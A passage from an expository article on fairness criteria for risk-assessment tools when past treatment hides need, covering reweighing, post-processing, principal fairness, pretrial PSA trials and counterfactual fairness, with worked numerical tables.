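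The theorem also requires that some people in need in each group went untreated. If everyone in need in a group had a tutor and passed, the records would show none of that group's need.

The same condition applies to predictive parity, but separately for people the tool flagged and people it did not. Among flagged people, for instance, treatment must have lowered the rate of the bad outcome equally in each group.

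The equalized odds condition is more complicated because error rates also depend on how many people have each recorded outcome. For it to hold alongside counterfactual equalized odds, any difference between groups in the share of recorded failures who were flagged and treated must exactly offset the difference in the share who were flagged and untreated.

Balance conditions like these could hold by numerical coincidence, but Coston and colleagues saw no reason to expect one. They therefore also gave independence conditions, which are stricter and easier to interpret, and any of which guarantees the corresponding balance condition:

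| Parity on Y | Independence conditions that carry it over to Y0 |
|---|---|
| Base rates | Among people with the same Y0, treatment does not depend on group; Y1 and D jointly do not depend on group |
| Predictive parity | The same two conditions among people with the same S |
| Equalized odds | Neither Y nor Y0 depends on group; among people with the same S and Y0, treatment does not depend on group; Y1, S and D jointly do not depend on group |

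These conditions fail easily. In the class whose tutor helps only boys, Y1 depends on group. Coston and colleagues imagine another class where the tutoring session clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys get a tutor and treatment depends on group. They also cite research suggesting that in child welfare and criminal justice, people of some races are more likely than others at the same risk to face intervention.

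Predictive parity would require the prediction to contain everything that group membership reveals about who gets treatment, beyond what the potential outcomes already reveal. There is no particular reason to expect this from a tool trained to predict Y.

The independence conditions are sufficient but far from necessary, which matters most for equalized odds. If nobody received treatment, Y equals Y0 and parity carries over, yet the conditions still fail whenever base rates differ. Parity would also carry over in the tutoring example if teachers reached 60 per cent of minority students in need with a success rate of 0.4, and 40 per cent of majority students in need with a success rate of 0.6. The rescue rate would then be 0.24 in both groups, and the tool would flag 63 per cent of students in need in each, despite different need rates, amounts of tutoring and quality of tutors. An analyst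 who finds that the independence conditions fail therefore still has to calculate whether harm occurred.

The theorems rest on consistency and the mild requirement about untreated people. They do not assume ignorability, so they hold even if teachers acted on information missing from the data. Checking a balance condition in real data is harder, because both sides of the problem involve people whose untreated outcome nobody saw.

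### Reweighing the training data

In 2020 Coston and colleagues tried two standard fairness adjustments on their simulated data, where the two groups had equal need but one had received much more treatment.

The first adjustment, reweighing, comes from Kamiran and Calders. It changes how much each person counts when a model is trained, so that group and recorded outcome become statistically independent. A person in group a with outcome y gets the weight

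w = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

Reweighing gives more weight to people whose combination of group and recorded outcome is rarer than it would be if the two were independent, and less weight to people whose combination is more common than that. In the simulation, reweighing equalised the recorded base rates as intended, but it made the untreated base rates unequal, which had been equal however strongly treatment favoured one group.

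A simplified version makes the arithmetic visible. Take two groups of 100 people with 40 in need in each, a treatment that always works, and random assignment that reaches 40 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of the other:

| | Less-treated group | More-treated group |
|---|---|---|
| People in need | 40 | 40 |
| Recorded bad outcomes | 24 | 12 |
| Weight on each recorded bad outcome | 0.75 | 1.50 |
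| Weight on each recorded good outcome | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| Recorded base rate after weighting | 18% | 18% |
| Untreated base rate after weighting | 35% | 44% |

After weighting, the more-treated group appears to have the greater need. Weighting counts the group's few recorded bad outcomes more heavily, but it does not remove the need among members whose outcomes were good because they were treated.

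How much this matters depends on which outcome the model is trained to predict. A model of the untreated outcome, fitted to untreated people with these weights and using only group membership, would be badly wrong. It would estimate need at 32 per cent in the less-treated group and 52 per cent in the more-treated one, although their true need is equal. The weights would improve a model of the recorded outcome in one respect. Its predictions would change from 24 and 12 per cent to 18 per cent for both groups, which is correctly equal but still less than half their true need. The simulation measured base rates in the weighted data, and an unequal base rate there does not always mean an unfair model.

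Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) later examined the effect on trained models directly in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, using simulated data in which the recorded outcome was accurate, with nothing hidden by treatment or poor record-keeping. One group made up a fifth of the population and had a base rate of 13.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the rest. Reweighing narrowed the gap in false negative rates, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the smaller group. That group's false negative rate rose from 30.7 to 36.8 per cent, which meant about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so accuracy alone would not have shown the shift.

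The mechanism is simple for a logistic regression that includes group membership. Reweighing moves each group's predicted risk towards that of the whole population, by

logit P(Y = 1) − logit P(Y = 1 | A = a)

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. A small group has little influence on the population average and so has further to move. Ionescu and colleagues add that the adjustment may help where a group's cases are under-recorded. They give the example of postpartum depression in minority groups whose members are less likely to be screened.

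Successful treatment also makes need look rarer than it is, and in the tutoring example reweighing would worsen this error for the minority. At q = 0.8 the minority's recorded failure rate is 20.8 per cent and the majority's is 13.6, for an average of 15.8. The formula multiplies the odds of failure by about 0.71 for every minority student and by 1.19 for every majority student. Tutoring has already hidden nearly half of the minority's need, and reweighing would lower the group's predicted risk further because its recorded rate is still higher than the majority's.

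### Post-processing the scores

The second adjustment was a version of equalized odds post-processing for scores between 0 and 1. It uses average scores in place of flags, so the false negative rate becomes the average of 1 minus the score among people with the bad outcome, and the false positive rate becomes the average score among people with the good outcome. Coston and colleagues applied it to the scores of an untreated-risk model that was already fair when measured against Y0:

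| | Less-treated, before | Less-treated, after | More-treated, before | More-treated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate, against Y | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| False positive rate, against Y | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| False negative rate, against Y0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| False positive rate, against Y0 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The adjustment removed a two-point gap on the recorded outcome but created a six-point gap on the untreated outcome. The less-treated group had higher rates of both kinds of error. Because the treatment was beneficial, people who had been less likely to receive it would also be more likely to be overlooked in future.

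The more-treated group lost too, as its false negative rate rose from 0.50 to 0.58. Most of the damage in this experiment is therefore a general loss of accuracy, and the six-point gap comes on top of it. Coston and colleagues repeated the exercise with weaker treatments and with treatment rates that were closer together:

| Treatment cuts risk to | Tilt towards one group | Less-treated, after | More-treated, after |
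|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of its untreated level | Strong | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 10% of its untreated level | Moderate | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 30% of its untreated level | Strong | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 30% of its untreated level | Moderate | 0.65 | 0.64 |

These are false negative rates against Y0, which were within a point of 0.50 in every case before the adjustment. With the weaker treatment, the gap between groups nearly disappears, and a one-point difference may be noise, but both groups' rates still rise to about 0.65. In the weaker settings, someone who checked only for equality between groups would find little wrong with the adjustment, even though it made the tool considerably worse for both groups.

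### Why different groups lose

In the tutoring example the group that had received more treatment lost. In the post-processing experiment it was the group that had received less. Both results follow from one equation, which extends the tutoring formula by letting f, the share of rescued people whom the tool flags, take any value:

cTPR = TPR − r × (TPR − f)

TPR is the true positive rate measured against the recorded outcome, and the adjustment has made it equal across groups. The equation assumes that treatment never causes the bad outcome.

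If the tool flags rescued people less often than recorded failures, f is below TPR and each rescue lowers the cTPR, so the group with more rescues does worse. This happens in the tutoring example, where f is 0.1 and TPR is 0.8. If the tool flags rescued people more often than recorded failures, f is above TPR and each rescue raises the cTPR, so the group with fewer rescues does worse.

The scores in the second experiment fit the latter pattern. Before the adjustment, people in the more-treated group with a recorded bad outcome averaged 0.42, while everyone in need in that group averaged 0.50. Rescued people must therefore have averaged more than 0.50, ignoring the few people in the simulation who had the bad outcome only because of treatment. Rescued people scored high because treatment went more often to high-risk people, and a model of untreated risk does not lower its estimate when treatment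 succeeds.

Post-processing brought the average score of recorded failures to 0.37 in both groups. The more-treated group had many rescued people with high scores, which raised its average for everyone in need to 0.42. The less-treated group had fewer such people, and its average for everyone in need was 0.36.

A tool that predicts the recorded outcome well will tend to overlook rescued people, since their records show a good outcome. Equalising its error rates on Y is then likely to hurt the group that past treatment helped most. A tool that predicts untreated need well will keep flagging them, and equalising its error rates on Y is more likely to hurt the group that past treatment neglected. Real tools fall somewhere between the two, and f may differ between groups, so the direction has to be calculated each time:

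1. Estimate each group's rescue rate r, from the share of people in need who had treatment and how often it worked.
2. Estimate f, the share of rescued people whom the tool flags, separately for each group.
3. Put both into the equation with the adjusted tool's TPR.
4. Compare each group's result with the other's, with its own cTPR before the adjustment, and with the share of people in need who received treatment under the old decisions.

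Neither r nor f is visible in the records, because rescued people look the same there as people who were never at risk. Estimating r and f requires causal assumptions. With such estimates, Mishler and colleagues can also correct the error rates using a linear program.

Other faults in a label can also mislead in either direction. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports tests of software that outlines objects in pictures, with clean labels for comparison. When one group's labelled outlines were too large, the measured performance gap was 8.3 points and the true gap was 1.7. When they were too small, the measured gap was smaller than the true one. Closing the measured gap could therefore have widened the true one.

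### Calculating with incomplete records

Many institutions cannot complete the first step. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six fairness adjustments on a student early-warning model built from 168,550 records at a public college in Ontario. The college had run warning tools and support programmes for years, but the researchers had no record of which students received help, so nobody can tell how many students in each group that help rescued. The researchers who studied Wisconsin's dropout warnings also lacked this record.

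Even when measured against recorded completion, the adjustments mostly moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them favoured groups that were already better off, because the implementations used group size to decide who was disadvantaged. McConvey and colleagues used their own replica of the college's commercial system, so the exact error rates may not apply to the original, but the missing treatment records would be a problem for both systems.

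An analyst in that position can still ask how large a difference in rescue rates would matter. If the tool flags 80 per cent of recorded failures and 10 per cent of recorded passes, and flags rescued people at the same rate as other passes, each ten-point difference in rescue rates opens a seven-point gap in cTPR. The analyst may be able to judge from programme budgets or staff recollections whether a ten-point difference is plausible, and these sources are also a reason to start recording D.

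Where treatment records exist, whether a loss shows up can depend on the choice of groups. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2022), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, warned that a model which discriminates against a group can appear fair if past treatment was more common or more effective in some groups than in others. They measured error rates against Y0 for combinations of age and race, using data from 3,519 COVID-19 patients from 2020 and 2021. A health system in the American Midwest had used the risk score they examined to help decide whom to transfer to specialised hospitals.

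Wastvedt and colleagues found that most of the inequality was between older and younger patients, with some differences by race within each age group. An analysis by race alone would have averaged over the larger difference. Dividing patients by both age and race also makes the groups smaller, and there were too few younger Black patients to calculate a confidence interval for their false negative rate. They suggest reporting the largest difference between any two groups alongside the average, because a serious loss in one small group can have little effect on an average of many minor differences.

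A lower cTPR is a loss to a group only when being flagged brings help. If a flag leads to detention, a lower cTPR means that more of the group's members who would reoffend go free, and the people harmed may be their victims. Even a benefit can do harm, as when a borrower cannot repay a loan.

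## Choosing which potential outcomes to compare groups on

Comparing groups on Y0 instead of Y stops past treatment from hiding need, but it still puts together people whom treatment would affect differently. Of the four invented pupils, Ruth, Tom and Paul would fail without a tutor. With a tutor, Ruth and Tom would pass, but Paul would still fail. An analyst has to decide whether Paul belongs in the same comparison as the other two.

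### Two criteria

When applied to the decision D instead of the flag S, counterfactual equalized odds requires that people with the same Y0 have the same chance of treatment in both groups.

Mishler and colleagues chose Y0 because "no intervention" is a natural baseline in most places that use risk tools, and many tools estimate only the risk under that baseline. They call a violation of this equality discriminatory disparate impact, after the US legal doctrine against practices that unjustifiably harm a protected group, whatever the intent. For example, a court would violate this equality if, among defendants who would not reoffend if released, it detained black defendants more often than white defendants.

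Equal error rates in S may not produce equal error rates in D, because judges and teachers can use a flag as they like. Mishler and colleagues show that equality does carry over if decision-makers rely only on the flag and on other information that, among people with the same Y0, is unrelated to both the flag and group. Demographic parity and predictive parity have no such guarantee.

Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, separate Paul from Ruth and Tom. They sort people by both potential outcomes into principal strata, a concept that the statisticians Frangakis and Rubin introduced in 2002. Principal fairness requires that the decision not depend on group within any stratum:

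P(D = 1 | Y0 = i, Y1 = j, A = 0) = P(D = 1 | Y0 = i, Y1 = j, A = 1), for every i and j

The idea is that a decision-maker should not discriminate among people whom the decision would affect in the same way. In Imai and Jiang's example, a judge detains (D = 1) or releases (D = 0) people awaiting trial, and Y = 1 if the person commits a new crime before the case ends.

| Stratum | Y0 | Y1 | New crime | Matching pupils |
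|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | Never | Ines |
| Preventable | 1 | 0 | Only if released | Ruth, Tom |
| Dangerous | 1 | 1 | Either way | Paul |
| Backlash | 0 | 1 | Only if detained | None |

### The detention table

Imai and Jiang invented a court that handles 500 people from each group:

| Stratum | Group 0, detained | Group 1, detained | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 30 of 150 | 40 of 200 | 20% in both |
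| Preventable | 70 of 140 | 80 of 160 | 50% in both |
| Dangerous | 120 of 150 | 80 of 100 | 80% in both |
| Backlash | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50% in both |
| Everyone | 250 of 500 | 220 of 500 | 50% and 44% |

The court satisfies principal fairness exactly. The same 1,000 decisions look different when an auditor sorts people by Y or by Y0:

| People compared | Group 0, detained | Group 1, detained |
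|---|---|---|
| Recorded as reoffending (Y = 1) | 150 of 250, or 60% | 100 of 200, or 50% |
| Not recorded as reoffending (Y = 0) | 100 of 250, or 40% | 120 of 300, or 40% |
| Would reoffend if released (Y0 = 1) | 190 of 290, or 66% | 160 of 260, or 62% |
| Would not reoffend if released (Y0 = 0) | 60 of 210, or 29% | 60 of 240, or 25% |

The people who would reoffend if released come from two strata, dangerous and preventable, and the court detains dangerous people more often. Dangerous people make up 150 of the 290 in group 0 but only 100 of the 260 in group 1. Because of this difference, the detention rates are 19/29 in group 0 and 16/26 in group 1, which violates counterfactual equalized odds even though the court treats each stratum identically in both groups.

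When groups are compared on recorded reoffending, the court's decision also helps determine who is in the comparison. Dangerous people always enter the records. Preventable people enter only if the court released them, and backlash people only if it detained them. Group 0's 250 recorded reoffenders are 150 dangerous people (120 of them detained), 70 preventable people (all released) and 30 backlash people (all detained). Group 1's 200 are 100 dangerous people (80 of them detained), 80 preventable people and 20 backlash people. Dangerous people make up 60 per cent of recorded reoffenders in group 0 and 50 per cent in group 1, which pushes up group 0's detention rate.

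Among people with no recorded offence, the two groups' rates happen to be equal, at 40 per cent, so an auditor who checked only this half of observational equalized odds would have found no disparity. Demographic parity also fails, and so does predictive parity, because 60 per cent of the people detained in group 0 went on to reoffend, compared with 45 per cent in group 1.

### When the criteria agree

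Imai and Jiang prove that principal fairness implies counterfactual equalized odds if, among people with the same Y0, Y1 does not depend on group. In the table, both groups would need the same share of dangerous people among those who would reoffend if released, and the same share of backlash people among those who would not. The groups could still differ in how many people would reoffend if released.

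If Y1 is the same for everyone, the two criteria are equivalent. For example, if nobody could commit a crime in detention, only the safe and preventable strata would remain.

Under the stronger condition that the whole mix of strata is the same in both groups, principal fairness also implies demographic parity, predictive parity and observational equalized odds. If detention also never causes a crime, those three criteria together imply principal fairness. Imai and Jiang expect the mix to differ between the groups in many applications, because discrimination shapes people's social and economic circumstances and, through them, their potential outcomes.

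Counterfactual equalized odds does not in general imply principal fairness. Suppose 100 pupils in each group would fail without a tutor (Y0 = 1), and a tutor would enable half of them to pass. The school tutors 50 of the 100 in each group. As a result, 40 of the tutored pupils pass in group 0, but only 10 do in group 1. The tutoring rate given Y0 = 1 is 50 per cent in both groups. But the school violates principal fairness, because it tutors 80 per cent of the pupils who would pass only with a tutor in group 0 and 20 per cent of those in group 1.

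### What speaks for each

Y0 suits decisions in which people have a duty to respond to danger. Mishler and colleagues point out that child-welfare call screeners must screen in any case where a child is in apparent danger, even if an intervention is unlikely to succeed. Sorting these children by whether help would work would use a factor that screeners must ignore.

Y0 is also easier to estimate. An analyst needs comparable people who went untreated, but does not need to know how each person's treated and untreated outcomes are related, which nobody observes. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (2023) proves that, without further assumptions, even unlimited data cannot show whether a decision satisfies principal fairness. Mishler and colleagues left out the pair of outcomes for a similar reason.

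Comparing groups on the pair of potential outcomes has another weakness when a treatment works badly for one group. In the class whose tutor helps only boys, every boy in need is in the preventable stratum and every girl in need is in the stratum of pupils who fail either way. No stratum of pupils in need contains both, so a school could tutor all of these boys and none of these girls without violating principal fairness. It would violate counterfactual equalized odds. A different tutor might help the girls, but an analyst who compared pupils only within strata would have no reason to suggest one.

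Comparing groups on both potential outcomes together is more useful when a decision's effects vary and the decision-maker has no duty that determines who should receive it. Imai and Jiang mention loans, which affect a household's finances, and university admissions, which affect later wages. A bank needs to know how a household would fare both with and without a loan to judge whether the loan would help or ruin it. A court may want to know whether it detains people whose crimes detention would prevent or people who would offend either way. Choosing recipients by how much they would gain is a different approach, because it sets a goal for the decisions and does not by itself require equality between groups.

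### A randomised trial of a pretrial score

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, measured principal fairness in a real court through a trial they ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The trial concerned the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores an arrested person's risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. The PSA uses age and criminal history but not race or gender, and a separate formula turns the scores into a bail recommendation.

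A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. If the number ended in an even digit, the judge received a printout of the scores and the recommendation. Otherwise, the judge decided without them. The analysis used preliminary data from the first 12 months of cases, with a year of follow-up. It covered 1,891 people, 400 of them women, and counted only each person's first arrest in the period.

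Judges chose between a signature bond (release on a written promise), a cash bond below $1,000 and a larger one. They gave signature bonds in about three-quarters of cases. With three possible decisions, the preventable stratum splits into "easily preventable" people, for whom a small cash bond would be enough, and "preventable" people, who would need a large one. For missed court dates, the researchers estimated that 67 per cent of people were safe, 6 per cent easily preventable, 7 per cent preventable and 20 per cent dangerous (their term was "risky"). For violent crime, they estimated that more than 90 per cent were safe.

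Within each stratum, they compared groups on the chance of a cash bond, with and without the PSA:

gap = |P(cash bond | stratum, women) − P(cash bond | stratum, men)|

Even without the PSA, judges seemed more likely to impose a cash bond on men than on women in the same stratum. On average, the gap was wider when judges had the PSA. When the outcome was violent crime, the increase was large and statistically significant in every stratum except the safe one. The gap seems to have widened partly because judges who saw the PSA became more lenient towards women at all risk levels. For violent crime, they also appeared to become stricter with men in the riskier strata.

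For race, the researchers compared white with non-white men, since there were too few women to divide by race. They found no statistically significant effect of the PSA on the racial gap, but a gap could have existed both with and without it.

The gender result is fragile because only 109 of the 1,891 people had a new violent offence on record, and most of the 1,891 were men. The estimates also rely on the assumptions that a harsher bond never makes anyone more likely to offend, which rules out the backlash stratum, and that the data include everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the outcome. But judges sometimes heard about a person's job, family and time in the area, and the researchers had none of this information.

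The researchers tested how much such gaps in the data might matter by assuming a hidden link between decisions and risk. The estimated effects of the PSA within strata changed little, but the estimates for women became very uncertain when the link was strong. The researchers called their results preliminary and warned that factors correlated with gender or race could explain them.

### Objections to comparing people within strata

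In *Discussion of 'Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making'*, Stensrud, Didelez and Sarvet (2023) objected that the trial's quantities depend on notions and assumptions for which nobody can ever obtain evidence. Another discussant, Dawid, thought it was enough to compare decisions and later outcomes with and without the PSA.

In *Reply to the discussants of "Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making"*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) answered that the simple comparison could mislead. If judges with the PSA were harsher and crime fell, they might still have been harsh to many people who would never have offended. Evaluating the PSA requires knowing whether it leads judges to be harsher in the cases where harshness prevents a crime.

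This answers Dawid well but only partly defends using the pair of potential outcomes. A harsh decision is unnecessary if the person would not have offended after release, which depends only on Y0. The pair is needed to distinguish preventable people from dangerous ones.

A different objection is that a court can treat groups equally within every stratum and still detain one group far more often. Principal fairness holds in the detention table, where the overall rates are 50 and 44 per cent, but it would also hold if they were much further apart. If the court still detains 80 per cent of dangerous people and 20 per cent of safe people, a group that is nine-tenths safe has a detention rate of 26 per cent, and a group that is nine-tenths dangerous has a rate of 74 per cent.

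Imai and Jiang reply that the decision cannot change anyone's stratum, and that belonging to a racial group does not in itself make a person dangerous. They attribute the difference in the mix of strata between racial groups to history, parents' circumstances and people's own experiences. If they are right, stratum would be unrelated to race among people alike in all those respects, so principal fairness would imply equal detention rates.

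But Imai and Jiang warn against using this result to justify comparing people only within such categories, because some of the factors may be such close proxies for race that the comparison would allow discrimination through them. More generally, fairness within subgroups does not guarantee fairness overall, or vice versa. This problem, known as infra-marginality, also affects counterfactual equalized odds. In their 2023 reply, Imai and colleagues wrote that the choice of factors is a question for policymakers and society, not for statistics.

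Fair treatment within strata can produce the overall gap, but that does not show that the gap is acceptable. The strata also share the label's faults. When a "new crime" means a new arrest, for example, uneven policing affects which stratum a person is placed in. An audit of principal fairness should therefore report each group's overall detention rate and estimated mix of strata alongside the comparison within strata.

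### Later analyses, 2024 to 2026

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, went back to the 1,891 Dane County cases using only Y0. With D = 1 for any cash bond, the two kinds of error are

wrongly lenient: P(D = 0, Y0 = 1) = P(D = 0, Y = 1)

wrongly harsh: P(D = 1, Y0 = 0) = P(Y0 = 0) − P(D = 0, Y = 0)

The records contain everything here except P(Y0 = 0). Because a case number decided who got the PSA, that share is the same in both arms of the trial, apart from chance, and subtracting one arm from the other cancels it. The analysis can therefore show how the PSA changed judges' errors in each group without assuming ignorability, as long as the PSA affected outcomes only through the judge's decision. It cannot show whether two groups have equal error rates, because each rate has the group's own unknown share in the denominator.

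Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA made no statistically significant difference to judges' errors, either overall or by race or gender. They also asked what would happen if courts always followed the recommendation. No court in the trial did this, so they could only calculate a range. Even so, following the recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bonds than judges imposed, especially for non-white people. The data were interim and covered about 40 per cent of the trial's cases.

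*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to the PSA with different biases, and examines how the estimate of the PSA's average effect on decisions changes. The simulation did not change the recorded outcomes, so it offers no new evidence about defendants. A review, *Man and machine* (2026), concludes that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If so, an audit of the score alone will miss much of what determines who stays in jail, and the comparison should include the judges' decisions.

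In the newest trial, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 first-arrest cases from four Utah counties, where chance again decided whether the judge saw the PSA. Utah judges make this first decision from files, without a hearing. Ignorability is more plausible here than in Dane County because the researchers obtained the same files, including the police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Utah judges were also harsher than the PSA's recommendations, while Dane County judges tended to be more lenient. In Utah, judges imposed cash bail against the PSA's recommendation of release in 52.7 per cent of all cases when they did not see the PSA, and in 46.1 per cent when they did.

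In this paper, Imai and colleagues use the pair again, assigning a value to each decision in each stratum and adding up the results. A conventional risk score corresponds to the special case in which safe and backlash people count the same, as do preventable and dangerous people. Whether judges did better with the PSA depended on the values chosen and on whether the analysis used Y0 or the pair. For missed court dates, a rule optimised on the pair could recommend much less cash bail than one optimised on Y0, even when both treated imposing bail as equally undesirable. The main results concern total value and do not compare groups.

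The researchers avoided having to estimate how Y0 and Y1 go together by assuming that the value of a decision is the sum of a part that depends on Y0 and a part that depends on Y1. If V is the net value of imposing bail instead of releasing someone, this means that

V(preventable) + V(backlash) = V(safe) + V(dangerous)

Suppose a court counts bail as a loss of 1 for anyone whose behaviour it would not change, whether safe or dangerous. If preventing a crime is worth 5, then V is 4 for preventable people. The shortcut then requires V to be −6 for backlash people, which means counting a crime that bail causes as a loss of exactly 5. A court that gave more weight to crimes it causes than to crimes it prevents, on the principle of doing no harm, could not use the shortcut unless it set different values of V for safe and dangerous people.

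## Requiring the same prediction had the person belonged to another group

Counterfactual fairness compares each person with a version of herself who belongs to the other group, whereas the criteria based on Y0, or on Y0 and Y1 together, compare different people, such as girls who need a tutor with boys who need one. Applying counterfactual fairness requires a model of how group membership shapes people's lives. When people who are flagged receive help, enforcing the criterion can take that help away from the group it was meant to protect.

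### The definition and how to compute it

Write S(A←a) for the prediction a person would get if her group were a and everything that depends on group had changed accordingly. A tool is counterfactually fair if, for all features x, groups a and a′ and predictions s,

P(S(A←a) = s | X = x, A = a) = P(S(A←a′) = s | X = x, A = a)

Both sides describe people whose actual features are x and whose actual group is a. The left side is the distribution of their actual predictions, and the right side is the distribution they would have had in group a′. The features x only identify these people and may change with the group. For example, a girl might have had different grades if she had been a boy.

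The right side comes from a structural causal model with unobserved background factors U. Kusner and colleagues compute it in three steps, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Abduction: infer U from the person's recorded features and group.
2. Action: put the other group into the equations.
3. Prediction: recompute the features, and from them the prediction.

Suppose a school has girls (A = 0) and boys (A = 1), and discrimination in earlier schooling cost every girl ten points on a test:

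X = 50 + 10 × A + U

U stands for everything else that affects the score, and its distribution is the same in both groups. Without a tutor, pupils who score below 50 will fail the year. Nell, an invented pupil, scores 47.

1. From 47 = 50 + 0 + U, her U is −3.
2. Set A = 1.
3. Her score as a boy would have been 50 + 10 − 3 = 57.

A tool that flags every score below 50 flags Nell but would not have flagged her if she had been a boy, so it is not counterfactually fair. A tool that flags everyone whose U is below −5 makes the same decision about her in both cases. Kusner and colleagues prove that any tool is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that group membership does not affect, such as U.

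The fair tool has to know each pupil's group to work out U. Removing A from the inputs therefore doesn't guarantee fairness, as Kusner and colleagues show with an insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who drive no worse than anyone else. Pricing on colour alone overcharges that group. In a linear model, pricing on both colour and race is equivalent to pricing on aggressiveness, which is fair.

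Nell's record fits only one value of U, but a record often fits many. When it does, the three steps produce a distribution of predictions, which is why the definition uses probabilities.

The form of the equation matters too. In *On Learning and Testing of Counterfactual Fairness through Data Preprocessing*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022) worked out when two common shortcuts are valid. Adjusting each score for the difference in group averages works if belonging to a group shifts everyone's score by the same amount. If the shift varies from person to person, the analyst can match ranks instead, so that a girl at the 30th percentile of girls gets the score of a boy at the 30th percentile of boys. That works if the background factors push scores in the same direction in both groups. Under such conditions, Chen and colleagues can also test whether past decisions were fair, because fair decisions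 should be unrelated to group among people with the same adjusted features. It is harder to establish whether the conditions hold, because two models can fit the same data and still give different scores for Nell as a boy.

### How the criterion can take a tutor away

Suppose the school has 200 girls and 200 boys, with U spread evenly from −20 to 20 in each group.

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
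| Would fail without a tutor (Y0 = 1) | 100 | 50 |
| Flagged by the tool that uses X below 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Flagged by the tool that uses U below −5 | 75 | 75 |
| Flagged by the U tool and would fail without a tutor | 75 | 50 |

Each tool fills 150 tutoring places. The counterfactually fair tool leaves out 25 girls who will fail, including Nell, and gives their places to 25 boys who would have passed without tutoring. A boy with Nell's score of 47 has a U of −13, so he gets a tutor. Measured against Y0, its true positive rate is 75 per cent for girls and 100 per cent for boys.

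The tool treats Nell as if discrimination had never lowered her score, but she has to sit this year's exams with the preparation she actually got. Changing the cut-off would not solve this, because a counterfactually fair tool must treat a girl and a boy with the same U alike. With 150 places, such a tool can reach at most 125 of the 150 pupils in need.

Coston and colleagues rejected the criterion for risk assessment mainly on these grounds, warning that decisions based on a counterfactual group may further harm protected groups. They also objected that estimating such counterfactuals requires either a full causal model, which child-welfare agencies do not have, or giving up important predictors such as a family's history.

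The loss of accuracy has an exact size under some assumptions. In *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the assumptions are that U is independent of group and can be recovered from X and A. The most accurate counterfactually fair prediction is then an average of the best prediction for the person as she is and the best prediction for her counterfactual version, weighted by the size of each group. Every girl with a U between −10 and 0 will fail without a tutor, and every boy in that range will pass, so the best fair tool gives them all a risk of 50 per cent. For squared error, the cost is

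Var(A) × average over U of (P(Y0 = 1 | U, A = 1) − P(Y0 = 1 | U, A = 0))²

which here is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, compared with no error at all for the tool that uses the score. The cost is highest where group membership has most effect on need.

The same calculation helps a girl competing for a reward. Chen and colleagues imagine a girl who scores 85 but would have scored 95 if her family had given her the same educational resources as her brothers. A counterfactually fair admissions rule treats her score as 95 and ranks her above a boy who scored 85.

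Even then, she may face the same obstacles after admission. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) asks whether a lender helps a business owner by ignoring local prejudice that makes default more likely. Silva, who helped to invent the criterion, answers that an ordinary prediction can first screen out extreme cases, and that institutions could bear more of the consequences of failure, for instance through charity funds or schemes that let struggling students transfer. He also separates predictions from decisions, which can take other things into account. A school could therefore use U to judge a pupil's promise and still assign tutors according to untreated risk.

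### Comparing predictions only where the outcomes agree

Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, proposed a criterion that avoids some of this harm. Let Y(A←a) be the outcome a person would have had in group a. The parentheses distinguish it from Y0 and Y1, which refer to treatment. Individual equalized counterfactual odds requires

P(S(A←a) = s | X = x, Y(A←a) = y, A = a) = P(S(A←a′) = s | X = x, Y(A←a′) = y, A = a)

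The idea is that a patient and her counterfactual version should get the same prediction if they have the same outcome, but may get different predictions if their outcomes differ.

With no tutoring, Nell fails as a girl and passes as a boy, so the tool is allowed to flag her in one case and not the other. Pupils with a U below −10 fail either way, and those with a U of 0 or more pass either way, so the tool must make the same decision about each of these pupils whether the pupil is a girl or a boy. The tool that flags scores below 50 meets this requirement and flags all 150 pupils in need.

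Pfohl and colleagues argued that this suits medicine because errors in either direction can harm patients. Underestimating risk leaves disease untreated, while overestimating it brings side effects and costs. Counterfactual fairness fits better when everyone would prefer the same prediction whatever their outcome.

The price is a more demanding model. For each person and every group, it must supply:

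- the background factors that fit her record;
- the features she would have had in that group;
- the outcome she would have had there, generated from the same background factors as the features.

Generating the features and the outcome with separate models could pair one person's counterfactual features with another person's counterfactual outcome. The pair of outcomes that determines whether two predictions must match is also as hard to observe as a principal stratum, because each person belongs to only one group.

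### The hospital experiment

Pfohl and colleagues tried the criterion in 2019 on 129,633 adults admitted to Stanford's hospitals since 2010. The tool made its predictions just before midnight on the day of admission, using over 368,000 yes-or-no features such as past diagnoses and prescriptions. It predicted either a stay of at least seven days, which 20 per cent of patients had, or death in hospital, which occurred in 2.3 per cent. The researchers ran separate experiments for race, gender and age.

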